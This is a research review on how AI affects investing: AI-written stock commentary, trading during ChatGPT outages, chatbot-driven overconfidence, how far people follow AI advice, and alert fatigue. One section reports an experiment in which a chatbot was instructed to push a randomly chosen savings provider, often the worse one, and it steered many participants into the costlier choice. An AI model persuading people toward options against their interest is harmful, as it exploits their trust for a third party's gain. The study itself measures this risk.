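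On some websites, AI has written or helped to write whole articles. Seeking Alpha is a subscription site where outside contributors publish analysis of shares for a fee. Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou used detection software to estimate which of about 76,000 of its articles involved AI. *The AI Content Problem*, an account by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, with which Zou is associated, reports that the share of AI-assisted articles rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The share fell steeply after the site equated AI use with plagiarism and banned it in 2023.

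The researchers compared trading in the ten minutes after each article's publication with the ten minutes before. Volume rose by 15.6% after human-written articles and by 8.0% after AI-assisted ones. The AI-assisted articles also moved prices less, drew fewer comments and were less likely to become an editor's pick. The short window makes it less likely that other news explains the difference. But it doesn't control for differences between writers or companies, and those who use AI may be weaker analysts or choose less interesting companies.

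AI-assisted articles drew stronger reactions when they came from experienced contributors, who had been on the site for at least 18 months, than from those who had joined just after ChatGPT's launch. A person who knows a company can give the software useful material or remove its errors.

The weaker articles may still have helped the market as a whole. Contributors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who did not, and used some of the extra capacity to cover small companies that nobody else was writing about. At the peak of AI use, the share of companies with coverage on the site rose from roughly 40% to 47%. Liquidity improved by 5% to 6%, and prices adjusted to news faster. This fits the experience with template stories, where plain automated text made a difference partly because there would often have been no story otherwise.

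*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares Seeking Alpha, where more than 60 editors review articles before publication, with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where nobody reviews posts beforehand and many members share jokes and screenshots of high-risk trades. The researchers collected articles and posts from June 2022 to December 2024 and used the detector GPTZero to estimate the probability that AI had written each one.

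On Seeking Alpha, authors were 22% more likely to use AI when they covered a company for the first time in six months. The tone of readers' comments then varied about 10% less over the next ten days. Very positive AI articles preceded a return of about 0.35% over the following week, which did not reverse. The tone of the other articles on the site did not predict returns.

On WallStreetBets, AI use was 44% to 55% higher after periods of heavy buying by retail investors. The tone of AI posts strongly predicted the tone of the comments below them. Over the next five trading days, the shares traded more heavily and their prices swung more. The odds that a share would reach a 21-day high rose by 18%, and the odds of an extreme jump in its price rose by 44%.

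It is unclear whether AI-written posts on WallStreetBets cause the trading and large price jumps that follow them. People may use AI to write about shares that everyone is already buying, and the same trading and price jumps might have happened without the posts. Hirshleifer and colleagues describe these results as associations. Detector errors are a smaller concern. The detector rated almost nothing on either site as AI-written before ChatGPT existed, so it seldom mistakes human writing for AI writing. It may well miss AI text that a person has edited, which would make the differences look smaller than they are.

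### Why some studies find stronger reactions and others weaker ones

The findings look contradictory mainly because the researchers made different comparisons.

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Articles with an AI summary and articles without one | More trading and stronger reactions with the summary |
| Seeking Alpha, minutes after publication | AI-assisted articles and human-written articles | Volume up 8.0% for AI-assisted articles, 15.6% for human-written ones |
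| Seeking Alpha, the following week | Positive and negative AI articles | Higher returns after positive ones |
| WallStreetBets, the next five trading days | Posts with more and less sign of AI | More trading and larger price swings after AI posts |

The Journal's summary accompanies a reporter's article, so readers still get the interview or leaked document that made the story worth publishing, and they get to the main point sooner. An AI-assisted article on Seeking Alpha replaces one that a person might have researched alone. If the software mostly rearranges public information, readers have less reason to trade on it. A summary can therefore increase trading even though AI-assisted articles attract less of it than human ones. Trading was still higher after AI-assisted articles were published than in the minutes before.

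The two Seeking Alpha studies are harder to reconcile. Bradshaw and his co-authors found AI articles less informative, judging mainly by the immediate response, while Hirshleifer and colleagues found that AI articles predicted returns over the following week. The difference may come from timing. If readers initially ignored an AI article that contained something useful, volume would rise only a little at first and the price would catch up later. Alternatively, authors may have used AI for neglected companies, whose prices respond slowly to any news. The slow rise would then reflect the kind of company rather than the article's content. Separating these explanations would require comparing AI and human articles about the same company on similar news.

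The audience probably matters too. Seeking Alpha's average user is 46 and has $1.5 million to invest, and its authors are paid to produce original analysis. On WallStreetBets, a punchy post can succeed by amplifying a mood. The same model could write both kinds of text. Because the two sites differ in their editors, authors' incentives and readers, comparing them can't show which of these explains the difference in results.

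Trading volume is a poor measure of whether commentary helps people. The false tariff headline of April 2025 set off a huge amount of trading in ten minutes, but most people would have done better to ignore the headline.

### Trading when ChatGPT is down

ChatGPT outages provide a different kind of evidence because they take the tool away from everyone at once. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) measured the fall in trading during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from the university where Cheng teaches.

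The fall was larger for companies whose shareholders included more institutions that trade frequently, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, so some professional investors were probably using ChatGPT. Prices also varied less during the outages, and trades moved them less in the short run. Both changes would be expected if people with new information were trading less, because their trades tend to move prices more than trades by people who need cash.

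In a separate analysis of retail investors, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares five-minute trading intervals during outages with those outside them. Retail volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of retail trades was 6.3% lower. The results held after He excluded days with company news, days with major economic announcements, and outages shorter than half an hour. A placebo test found no significant effect.

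These studies are good evidence of reliance, since some trades evidently depended on ChatGPT being available. They don't show that ChatGPT recommended 6% of trades. A fund manager might have used it to summarise a filing, fix a spreadsheet formula or translate an announcement before placing an order she had already decided on. The outages also can't show overreliance, because nobody recorded ChatGPT's answers or whether users checked them.

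Some of the missing trades may also have happened later the same day, and an investor who waited an hour for the chatbot to return may have lost little. The long-run gain in price informativeness suggests that the delay harmed the market somewhat, but it doesn't show that any particular user gained from the chatbot.

The 6% figure is three years old and comes from a time when ChatGPT had few rivals. Cheng told Lee that large institutions now usually have several AI tools, so a failure of one should matter less. But more people also use these tools now, which should make a failure matter more. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a newer study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic of outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Covering all three should give a better picture of reliance today, now that users can often switch between them within a minute.

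Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a longer interruption. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts. A quiet period for Italian business is unlikely to explain this, since both groups faced the same company news. Because analysts write for investors, readers who lose access to a chatbot may also lose some of the human commentary it helped produce.

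Cheng also worries that if most investors use the same tool, the market would have "one voice" and a shared error could move everyone in one direction. University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that as investors use AI to interpret company disclosures, retail orders become more one-sided, particularly after good news. This could be because more people have understood the news correctly or because more have read the same mistaken summary, and order data alone can't distinguish the two.

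### Chatbots and inflated confidence

People who use a chatbot may overestimate their own skill. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, tested this in three experiments on investors. He theorizes that a back-and-forth conversation makes users feel in control of the answers, so they struggle to tell their own ability from the tool's and credit themselves with some of what the tool did.

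In the first experiment, participants read two companies' earnings releases and answered questions about their performance. One group typed questions to a fictional tool called FinGPT, which replied word by word in a chat window. A second group saw the same questions and answers as a fixed page of text. A third group worked without the tool. Croom then asked everyone how well they could answer such questions without help.

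The chat group rated their own ability higher than the other two groups did. The fixed-page group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group without the tool, so receiving help was not enough to inflate people's ratings. Learning more does not explain the chat group's greater confidence, because they did worse than the fixed-page group on a quiz about the information, even though both groups had received the same answers.

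Typing questions takes effort, which could have distracted people from the answers. In the second experiment, Croom had everyone type questions and varied only how interactive the tool was, for instance through its interface and the way it responded. The more interactive version again raised people's ratings of themselves, so typing questions can't explain the whole effect.

The third experiment added an investment decision and two levels of difficulty. Interactivity inflated people's self-ratings only when answering took more steps. Higher self-ratings went with greater willingness to invest. This matters because investors mostly use chatbots for the harder tasks of explaining and interpreting. After a chatbot explains a complicated set of accounts, an investor may feel ready to judge the next company without help.

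Croom gave both groups identical answers, which isolated the effect of conversation but also removed its main advantage. A real user can ask about a line she doesn't understand, which a fixed page may never explain. The experiments therefore don't show that investors learn less from chatbots overall. Willingness to invest, as measured in a laboratory, is also very different from placing an order with one's own money. The link to real trading rests on older research, not about AI, which found that investors who thought highly of their own ability traded more aggressively and often lost money as a result.

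The quiz result contrasts with the Wall Street Journal experiment, where summaries seemed to help recall. The Journal's readers had the full article below the summary and could connect the two. Croom's participants had the earnings releases too, but those in the chat group may have paid more attention to chatting than to what was said. That is a guess, since nobody has compared a chatbot with a fixed summary of the same news article on both recall and confidence.

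### Explanations that survive a correction

Readers can also misjudge how fully they have discarded information they know is false. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether a false explanation has a larger lasting effect on beliefs than a false recommendation. For each of four invented companies, 1,500 online participants estimated the percentage of analysts' ratings that were positive. Any percentage was equally likely at the outset, so the sensible starting guess was 50.

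Participants then saw one analyst's opinion, good or bad, for each of the four companies. For two of them, they also saw a short supporting story, such as one about a gifted leadership team that puts long-term value first. Each opinion had a 50% chance of being about a different company, which would make it worthless. Participants guessed, found out whether the opinion was relevant, and guessed again.

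Once participants knew that the opinion was about another company, they should have returned to 50. In the main experiment, they ended up 1.3 points away in the direction of the false opinion after a bare recommendation, and 4.2 points away after a story. In several later versions, the bare recommendation had almost no lasting effect.

| Version of the experiment | Points left by the recommendation alone | Points left by the recommendation with a story |
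|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Video of an animated analyst | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Video, participants confirm that they have read the correction | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Video, participants know beforehand that the opinion is irrelevant | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Text, neutral story | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The confirmation step rules out the possibility that people simply missed the correction. More surprisingly, a story still had an effect when people knew before reading it that it was about a different company. Musolff and colleagues suggest that a vivid story brings similar companies to mind, which shifts the reader's sense of how good the company is likely to be. After the correction, the reader can set aside the analyst's opinion but does not fully reverse that shift. Consistent with this, participants said they could picture the company more vividly after a false story, and their tone of voice when describing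 it aloud followed the story's direction more strongly.

The neutral story described a software company's offices, products and customers without praise or criticism. It left no statistically significant extra effect, and the researchers conclude that the extra effect comes from a story's praise or criticism. Their estimate is too imprecise to confirm this, because it is consistent with an extra effect of up to 2.4 points, as large as the one they found for persuasive stories in text.

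People were also slightly more confident after a false story than after a false recommendation (41.6 compared with 37.6 on a 100-point scale). When asked directly, many participants admitted that the story had influenced them, and these people accounted for most of the effect. Evidently, they could not remove the influence even though they knew about it. Those who denied any influence still moved by about one point.

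A shift of four points out of a hundred is modest, and participants had little financial reason to avoid it. Only one in ten could win the $30 bonus, and their chance of winning fell with the square of the error, so finishing at 54 instead of 50 cost less than a cent on average. People with real money at stake might correct themselves more carefully. But the stories were short, generic and about fictional companies. A detailed account of trouble at a company whose shares the reader already owns could well leave a stronger impression.

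The result suggests that a wrong explanation in automated commentary may do more lasting damage than a wrong alert. Consider an investor whose app reports an 8% fall and attributes it to a weak sales forecast. If both are wrong, she can check the price and forget the number, but she may still think of the company as struggling to sell its products, even though she accepts that there was no such forecast. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) found a related difference, that the effect of stories on beliefs fades more slowly than the effect of statistics.

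Numbers can also be hard to unlearn. *Learning versus Unlearning*, an experiment on retractions, found that people changed their beliefs about a third less when earlier information was withdrawn than when they received equivalent new information. They had to work out what a retraction implied for evidence they had already used. Participants in Musolff's experiment only had to return to 50, which may be why the bare recommendations had so little lasting effect.

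Publishers usually correct an automated summary by deleting the wrong sentence or adding a short note. Musolff and colleagues suggest that a correction may work better if it is also told as a story, for example by explaining concretely what really happened to the share price. They did not test such corrections, and one generated quickly by the same software could introduce a second false explanation.

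## How far people follow automated financial advice

People often follow advice only partway. An investor whose chatbot recommends holding far more shares may buy only a few more. The weight of advice measures how far people move toward a recommendation.

### Weight of advice

Researchers ask a person for an answer, show them the advice, and ask again. They then calculate:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

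Suppose an investor plans to keep 40% of her savings in shares. A chatbot recommends 70%, and she settles on 55%. She has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points between her plan and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept to 40% and 1 if she had adopted 70%. A negative weight would mean she had moved away from the advice.

A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. The method also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Many chatbot users never do this, so they may follow advice more closely than participants in experiments, who have an earlier answer to defend.

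A high weight is not overreliance unless the advice is known to be worse than the person's own judgement. If the two have unrelated errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of:

s² / (s² + a²)

s is the typical size of the person's error (its standard deviation) and a is the typical size of the advice's error. When they are equal, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. When the advice's errors are half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8, so someone who moves only halfway toward the advice gives it too little weight.

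People seem to adjust poorly to differences in how useful an algorithm's advice is. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's. The weight they gave the algorithm depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own knowledge.

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

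When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure misplaced reliance directly by looking only at cases where a person's first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right.

| Rate | Cases included | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | The first answer was right and the advice was wrong | The person accepts the wrong advice |
| Underreliance rate | The first answer was wrong and the advice was right | The person rejects the right advice |

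For example, an app might wrongly tell investors that a company missed its profit forecast. If 60 of them had already given the right answer and 24 of those change it, the overreliance rate is 40%. If the app is right on another question, and 10 of the 50 investors who started with the wrong answer keep it, the underreliance rate is 20%.

The overreliance and underreliance rates can each be misleading on their own. Someone who accepts all advice never rejects good advice, so their underreliance rate is zero, but their overreliance rate is 100%. If the app is right 95% of the time, this person will be too, so the cost of overreliance also depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much each mistake costs.

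These rates are hard to calculate for most investment decisions because nobody knows the right choice, such as what share of savings to hold in equities. Most experiments on financial advice therefore measure how far people follow it and provide much less evidence on whether they should.

### The Korean pension experiment

Choi and colleagues recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions leave the choice of investments, and the risk, to them. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. They were shown an AI recommendation next to their own allocation, which they could then revise. Their bonus, of up to 30,000 won (about $20), depended on how the final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

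The experiment took place in spring 2024 and used one recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo and one from GPT-4o, both leading OpenAI models at the time. Both models had the same product information, but GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money into the five riskiest products and GPT-4o put in 20%. Each model's answers also varied when the researchers repeated the question. They asked each model 100 times and used its most common allocation, which GPT-4 Turbo gave only 32 times and GPT-4o only 16.

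Each participant saw one of the two recommendations, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it. If everyone had followed their recommendation in full, the two groups' final portfolios would have differed as much as the recommendations did. The actual difference was 37% of that (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). For instance, the share of risky products differed by 40 percentage points between the recommendations and by about 14 points between the final portfolios.

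81% of participants revised their allocation, and 95% of these moved towards the recommendation. To calculate a single weight of advice for eleven numbers, the researchers measured how far each portfolio moved in the recommended direction. Suppose an investor has 40% in shares and 60% in bonds, and the advice is 70% and 30%. If she ends with 50% in shares, 40% in bonds and 10% in cash, her weight is 0.5, because she made a third of the recommended change in shares and two-thirds of the change in bonds. Her move into cash does not count because the advice did not recommend it.

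The average weight given to the advice was 0.51 among people who revised their decisions, and 0.41 when those who did not revise are counted as zero. Some of this change might have happened without the advice, since people often change their minds when they reconsider a decision. The 37% figure avoids this problem because both groups it compares had a second look. People's changes also closely followed the recommendation they had seen and were unrelated to the one they had not seen.

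The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return relative to that risk. People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher than the other group's and a volatility 2.1 points higher. The researchers compared the groups using the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility. If a safe investment returns 2%, a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and so does one with an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 20%.

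This result does not show that the advice was useless, because the study had no unadvised group for comparison. The average Sharpe ratio rose slightly after people saw a recommendation. But the researchers assumed that the products' returns are unrelated, and the gain disappears if the returns tend to move together even modestly. The risk result is firmer, and it is worrying because it implies that two employees with the same needs could take very different risks with their pensions just because they asked different chatbots.

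Half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. The explanation had no detectable effect on how closely they followed it. The share of the difference that reached final portfolios was 41% with the explanation and 32% without. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one. Only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. However, some may have formed this belief after rejecting the advice, to justify their decision.

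### Advice from a person, from AI or from both

All participants in the Korean study knew their advice came from AI, so the study can't show whether they would have followed a person's advice more closely. Other experiments vary the source of the advice.

*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes a test of 7,771 Canadians by the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's financial regulator. Participants divided a fictional $20,000 among shares, bonds and cash. A short questionnaire classed them as conservative, balanced or growth investors, and most then received a suggestion from a human adviser, a human adviser using an AI tool, or an AI tool alone. Some suggestions followed standard investment principles, and others plainly broke them, such as putting 75% of a conservative investor's money into shares.

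Participants followed Alex and Kai about equally closely. They stayed 8.9% closer to the suggestion when Alex used the AI tool than when he worked alone, but this difference was not statistically significant under the strict threshold the regulator had set to account for multiple comparisons. The effect of the source did not clearly depend on whether the advice was sound.

The regulator did not ask people to choose an allocation before they saw the suggestion, so nobody can calculate each person's weight of advice. But one group received no suggestion, and its average allocation gives a rough baseline. The table shows the percentage held in shares.

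| Investor type | No advice | Sound advice → average choice | Share of the gap closed | Unsound advice → average choice | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 20% → 28% | 47% | 75% → 45% | 25% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% → 47% | 32% | 20% → 35% | 29% |
| Growth | 57% | 80% → 63% | 26% | 15% → 50% | 17% |

All three types moved a smaller part of the way towards unsound advice. They may have recognised that it was poor, or given less weight to advice that was far from what they had in mind. The unsound advice still led conservative investors to hold about ten percentage points more in shares. This is good evidence of overreliance if one accepts the regulator's standard of soundness.

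The first round of the test shows why researchers need to know what people would choose without advice. In that round, people ended up closer to the unsound suggestions than to the sound ones, because the unsound suggestions put 20% in cash, which was roughly what people chose anyway. They seemed to be following the bad advice when they merely agreed with part of it. In the second round, the regulator set cash at 5% in every suggestion and added the group without advice. Allocations were then 74% closer to the sound suggestions. This figure overstates how well people recognised bad advice, because balanced and growth investors who received no advice were already much closer to the sound allocation on average.

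Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, found more resistance to AI. They ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans in total. In the largest, 1,800 people with investment experience forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year, read a forecast of 5%, and then forecast the return again. The text attributed the 5% to analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI model alone.

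People moved about halfway towards the analysts' forecast, and significantly less when the analysts had used AI. For AI alone, the reduction was significant when the researchers divided each person's expected return by how risky they thought the index was. Participants rated the forecast as most credible when it came from analysts and least credible when it came from AI alone. *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), a summary from Verdickt's employer, the University of Auckland, ranks the sources in the same order by how likely investors are to believe them.

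People also resisted forecasts that named ChatGPT as a source, so familiarity did not help. In another experiment, participants learned the source only after reading the forecast, and those who discovered that AI was involved then found it less credible. People moved further towards the forecast when told that the AI used ordinary least squares, a simple and long-established statistical method, but not when told that it used deep learning, which generally predicts share returns better.

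The two studies found different responses to advice from a person using AI. In Canada, people followed it at least as closely as advice from a person alone, while in the United States the use of AI made them more sceptical. This is probably partly because the human advisers differed. Alex was an unknown adviser at an invented firm, so an AI tool could plausibly make him seem more competent. Goldman Sachs analysts already have a reputation, and people who hear that they used AI may assume the forecast relied less on their own expertise. The Canadian participants had also answered questions about their age and attitude to risk, which may have made the AI's suggestion feel personal.

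### What a human adviser adds

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding a person to AI investment advice. They ran a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. The researchers built a machine-learning model that recommended how to invest, then showed its recommendations to bankers, who had the final say over a second set of advice. The bankers significantly changed the type of advice, but its average quality was no worse.

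Customers visiting a branch received money to invest, made their first decisions and assessed the risk of each loan. They then received one of three kinds of advice, chosen at random, before making their final decisions:

- the AI's advice;
- the advice that the bankers had finalised, described as the work of a banker and AI;
- the bankers' advice, described as coming from a banker, with no mention of AI.

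Customers followed advice from a banker and AI together more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. The researchers found no significant difference in how closely customers followed the advice when the bank mentioned only the banker. Customers should have followed it less closely in that case if they thought a banker and AI together gave better advice than either alone. An additional online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable with the source, and did not support the idea that they expected better advice.

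Involving a banker therefore seems to have made the advice more persuasive without improving it on average. However, the bankers had changed some recommendations, so customers in the two main groups did not see exactly the same advice. This could explain some of the difference between the groups, although the online experiment suggests that the banker's presence was the cause.

| Experiment | Decision | Comparison | Result |
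|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario Securities Commission | Divide a fictional $20,000 among shares, bonds and cash | A person, AI, or a person using AI | No statistically significant difference |
| Stradi and Verdickt | Forecast the return on US shares | Analysts, analysts using AI, or AI | Less movement towards the forecast when analysts used AI |
| Yang and colleagues | Invest money from the researchers in personal loans | AI, or AI with a banker who had the final say | Customers followed the advice more closely with a banker |

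Customers at the German bank gained financially from relying more on the banker's advice, because the advice was good. Had it been bad, relying on it more could have lost them money. This matters for regulation because rules often require human involvement to protect customers. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Canada does not let firms give investment recommendations without human oversight. If the person overseeing the system rarely corrects anything, the oversight may reassure customers more than it should.

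A banker who stops one disastrous recommendation in a thousand could still be worth having, even if their review doesn't improve the other 999. The experiment covered ordinary loan advice, so it provides little evidence about such rare cases. It also doesn't show how much the bankers checked, since they could have changed recommendations out of habit or to suit their own taste for risk.

### Chatbots that recommend the worse fund

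Overreliance is much easier to measure when one product is certainly worse. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, by the University of Bayreuth economists Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), set up such a choice. Participants in an online experiment decided how much to pay into a savings plan each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same imaginary index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage of the final value.

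Because both funds grow at the same rate, the fees alone decide which is better. If x is the regular payment, β the charge on each purchase and α the percentage taken at the end, the investor receives:

(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index

In an illustrative example, provider A charges $1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while provider B charges $5 and 2%. On a regular payment of $20, A leaves 19 × 0.90 = $17.10 before growth, and B leaves 15 × 0.98 = $14.70. On a payment of $100, A leaves $89.10 and B leaves $93.10. The two are equal at $50, with A leaving more on smaller payments and B on larger ones, whatever happens to the index. The right choice therefore does not depend on the investor's attitude to risk, but it is hard to see without the arithmetic.

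Some participants chose alone, and others could talk to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. In one version, the chatbot appeared neutral to participants. In another, they learned that it came from their bank, which had a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider.

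Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted that provider and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence in either direction.

If what people would have chosen without advice counts as their first answer, these figures give a minimum overreliance rate. Bad advice must have moved at least 29.3% of participants from the better provider to the worse one. Good advice raised the share choosing correctly by 23.6 points, so at most 76.4% would have chosen correctly without advice. If the estimates are accurate, at least 38% (29.3 divided by 76.4) of the people who would have chosen correctly followed the bad advice. By similar reasoning, good advice corrected at least a third of those who would have chosen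 wrongly, so the underreliance rate was at most two-thirds.

The 38% includes people who would have been right by luck, since a guess between two providers is right half the time. Someone who would otherwise guess can reasonably listen to an adviser. The mistake was to follow the chatbot without checking its advice against the fees, although checking was hard for anyone who did not know how to compare them.

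Other participants played human advisers and earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. The bank's chatbot influenced investors more than these advisers did. It raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 percentage points more than the human advisers did when promoting the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. These advisers were not professionals. The gap was narrower, but did not disappear, in a smaller comparison with people who said they worked as financial advisers.

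Greubel and colleagues then looked for an explanation of the chatbot's advantage in the conversations. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors and used similar arguments, often about fees, though the chatbot tended to write longer replies. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. The chatbot scored much higher, and the scores accounted for a considerable part of its advantage. But this is weak evidence about why people were persuaded, because GPT-5 mini had helped to write the conversations it was rating and may rate its own style more highly.

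### Algorithm appreciation

The chatbot's success fits research in which people prefer advice from machines. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports experiments in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph and forecasting how popular songs would be. Other researchers who were asked to predict the results had expected the opposite.

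The preference for algorithmic advice is sensible because algorithms often make better numerical forecasts than people do. Logg and her co-authors found that experienced forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result. The preference also weakened when people were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In finance, Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

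The Korean results are compatible with both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Participants gave the AI's recommendation an average weight of 0.41, which may reflect distrust of machines or a general habit of holding on to one's own view. Earlier research cited by Choi and colleagues found that people also give too much weight to their own first answer when the advice comes from another person. Only a comparison with human advice can show whether people discount AI advice more.

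Most experiments that compare automated and human advice use very different people as the human alternative, which seems the best single explanation for the mixed results. Stradi and Verdickt compared AI with Goldman Sachs, and AI did worse. In Bayreuth, GPT-5 mini competed mainly with untrained participants and did better, but its lead shrank against people who worked in finance. The Ontario test used an unknown adviser and found little difference. None of these experiments allowed a relationship to develop, so an investor choosing between a chatbot and a trusted adviser of ten years may respond differently.

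It also matters whether an experiment changes only the named source or the advice itself. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, then showed it to 285 American adults with the correct source label, the wrong one or none. The style affected judgements more widely than the label did. An expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, while advice in the expert's style was the most popular even without a label.

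This helps to reconcile the results from the American forecasts with those from the Bayreuth chatbot. Stradi and Verdickt kept the forecast the same and changed only who had supposedly made it, so participants had little else to react to. The Bayreuth chatbot could answer questions and give reasons for its advice, and good reasons may outweigh a general suspicion of AI. When participants in a later part of Stradi and Verdickt's main experiment received further information, such as earnings estimates, the source made no detectable difference to how they revised their expectations.

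Kapadia and colleagues measured only how comfortable people would feel following the advice, which may differ from what they would do. In Ontario, people reported slightly less trust in unsound advice from AI than in sound advice from a person, but they departed from the unsound advice about equally whatever its source. Studies that ask about trust will therefore tend to find more aversion to AI than studies that record decisions.

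Experience probably matters as well, because algorithm aversion is more common after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake, and most participants in these experiments had never seen their adviser make one. Chatbots also improved and gained many users over the period these studies cover, so the scepticism that Stradi and Verdickt measured in 2024 may have faded. The Bayreuth result is more recent and comes from decisions with money at stake, so it is the better guide to how people respond to a chatbot that argues for a product.

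## Why warnings are dismissed or missed

People sometimes override or ignore automated warnings that are right, just as they sometimes follow automated advice that is wrong. At Citigroup in 2022 and at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, software produced messages about a trading error before the error had caused any loss, but the people who received the messages overrode them or did not read them. These responses were not necessarily careless, because people judge a warning partly by the ones they have seen before, and most of those may well have been false.

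### Alert precision

How much attention an alert deserves depends on how often such alerts are right. The share of alerts that are right, called alert precision, can be very low even when the software is accurate, because the mistakes it checks for are rare.

In an invented example, one order in 10,000 is wrong, perhaps because a trader typed an extra zero. The software flags 99% of wrong orders but also 2% of correct ones. The table shows the results for a million orders, and how they would change if the software flagged only 0.1% of correct ones.

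| Per million orders | 2% of good orders flagged | 0.1% of good orders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong orders flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Good orders flagged | 19,998 | 1,000 |
| Alert precision | 0.5% (about 1 in 200) | 9% (1 in 11) |

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, leads to the same result:

alert precision = (e × d) / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

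Here e is the share of orders that are wrong, d is the share of wrong orders that the software flags, and f is the share of good orders it flags. Raising d from 99% to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only one real alert while about 20,000 false ones remained. For half the alerts to be real, the software could flag only about one good order in 10,000, which is about the same as the share of orders that are wrong.

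The share of alerts that are real also depends on how often orders are wrong. If a tool has failed and traders are entering orders in an unfamiliar way, one order in 100 might be wrong, and a third of the same software's alerts would then be real. A trader who dismisses alerts because they are nearly always false on ordinary days will make costly mistakes on such a day.

### From a reasonable choice to a habit

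If each alert takes two minutes to check and about 1 in 200 identifies a wrong order, a trader spends nearly seven hours checking alerts for each wrong order she finds. If her time costs $150 an hour, each check costs $5 and finding each wrong order costs about $1,000. Checking every alert is worthwhile only if the average wrong order would cost more than $1,000. With the better software, finding a wrong order costs about $55.

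Dismissing most alerts can therefore be a sensible response to poor software. But this calculation uses an average loss, and a few mistakes cost far more. Citigroup's $48 million loss in 2022 equals the cost of 9.6 million of these checks. A sensible trader would dismiss alerts about slightly large orders but look closely at alerts about enormous ones.

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less often or less carefully to alerts after seeing many that pointed to nothing. If about 1 in 200 alerts is correct, there is a 61% chance that the next 100 will all be false. A trader who closes them unread saves time on each one and probably suffers no consequences. Eventually she may dismiss alerts out of habit, before reading enough to judge them, especially when she is in a hurry. The software records the same click whether she made a decision or acted from habit, so a single override doesn't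 show which she did.

Managers can reinforce the habit of dismissing alerts. EY's *Rethinking transaction monitoring for AML* describes money-laundering investigators who spend their time clearing queues, and managers who measure success by how quickly staff close alerts. These investigators have little reason to spend an hour on a puzzling case. EY, a consultancy, presents this as a general impression, without measurements.

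### Measured false-alarm rates

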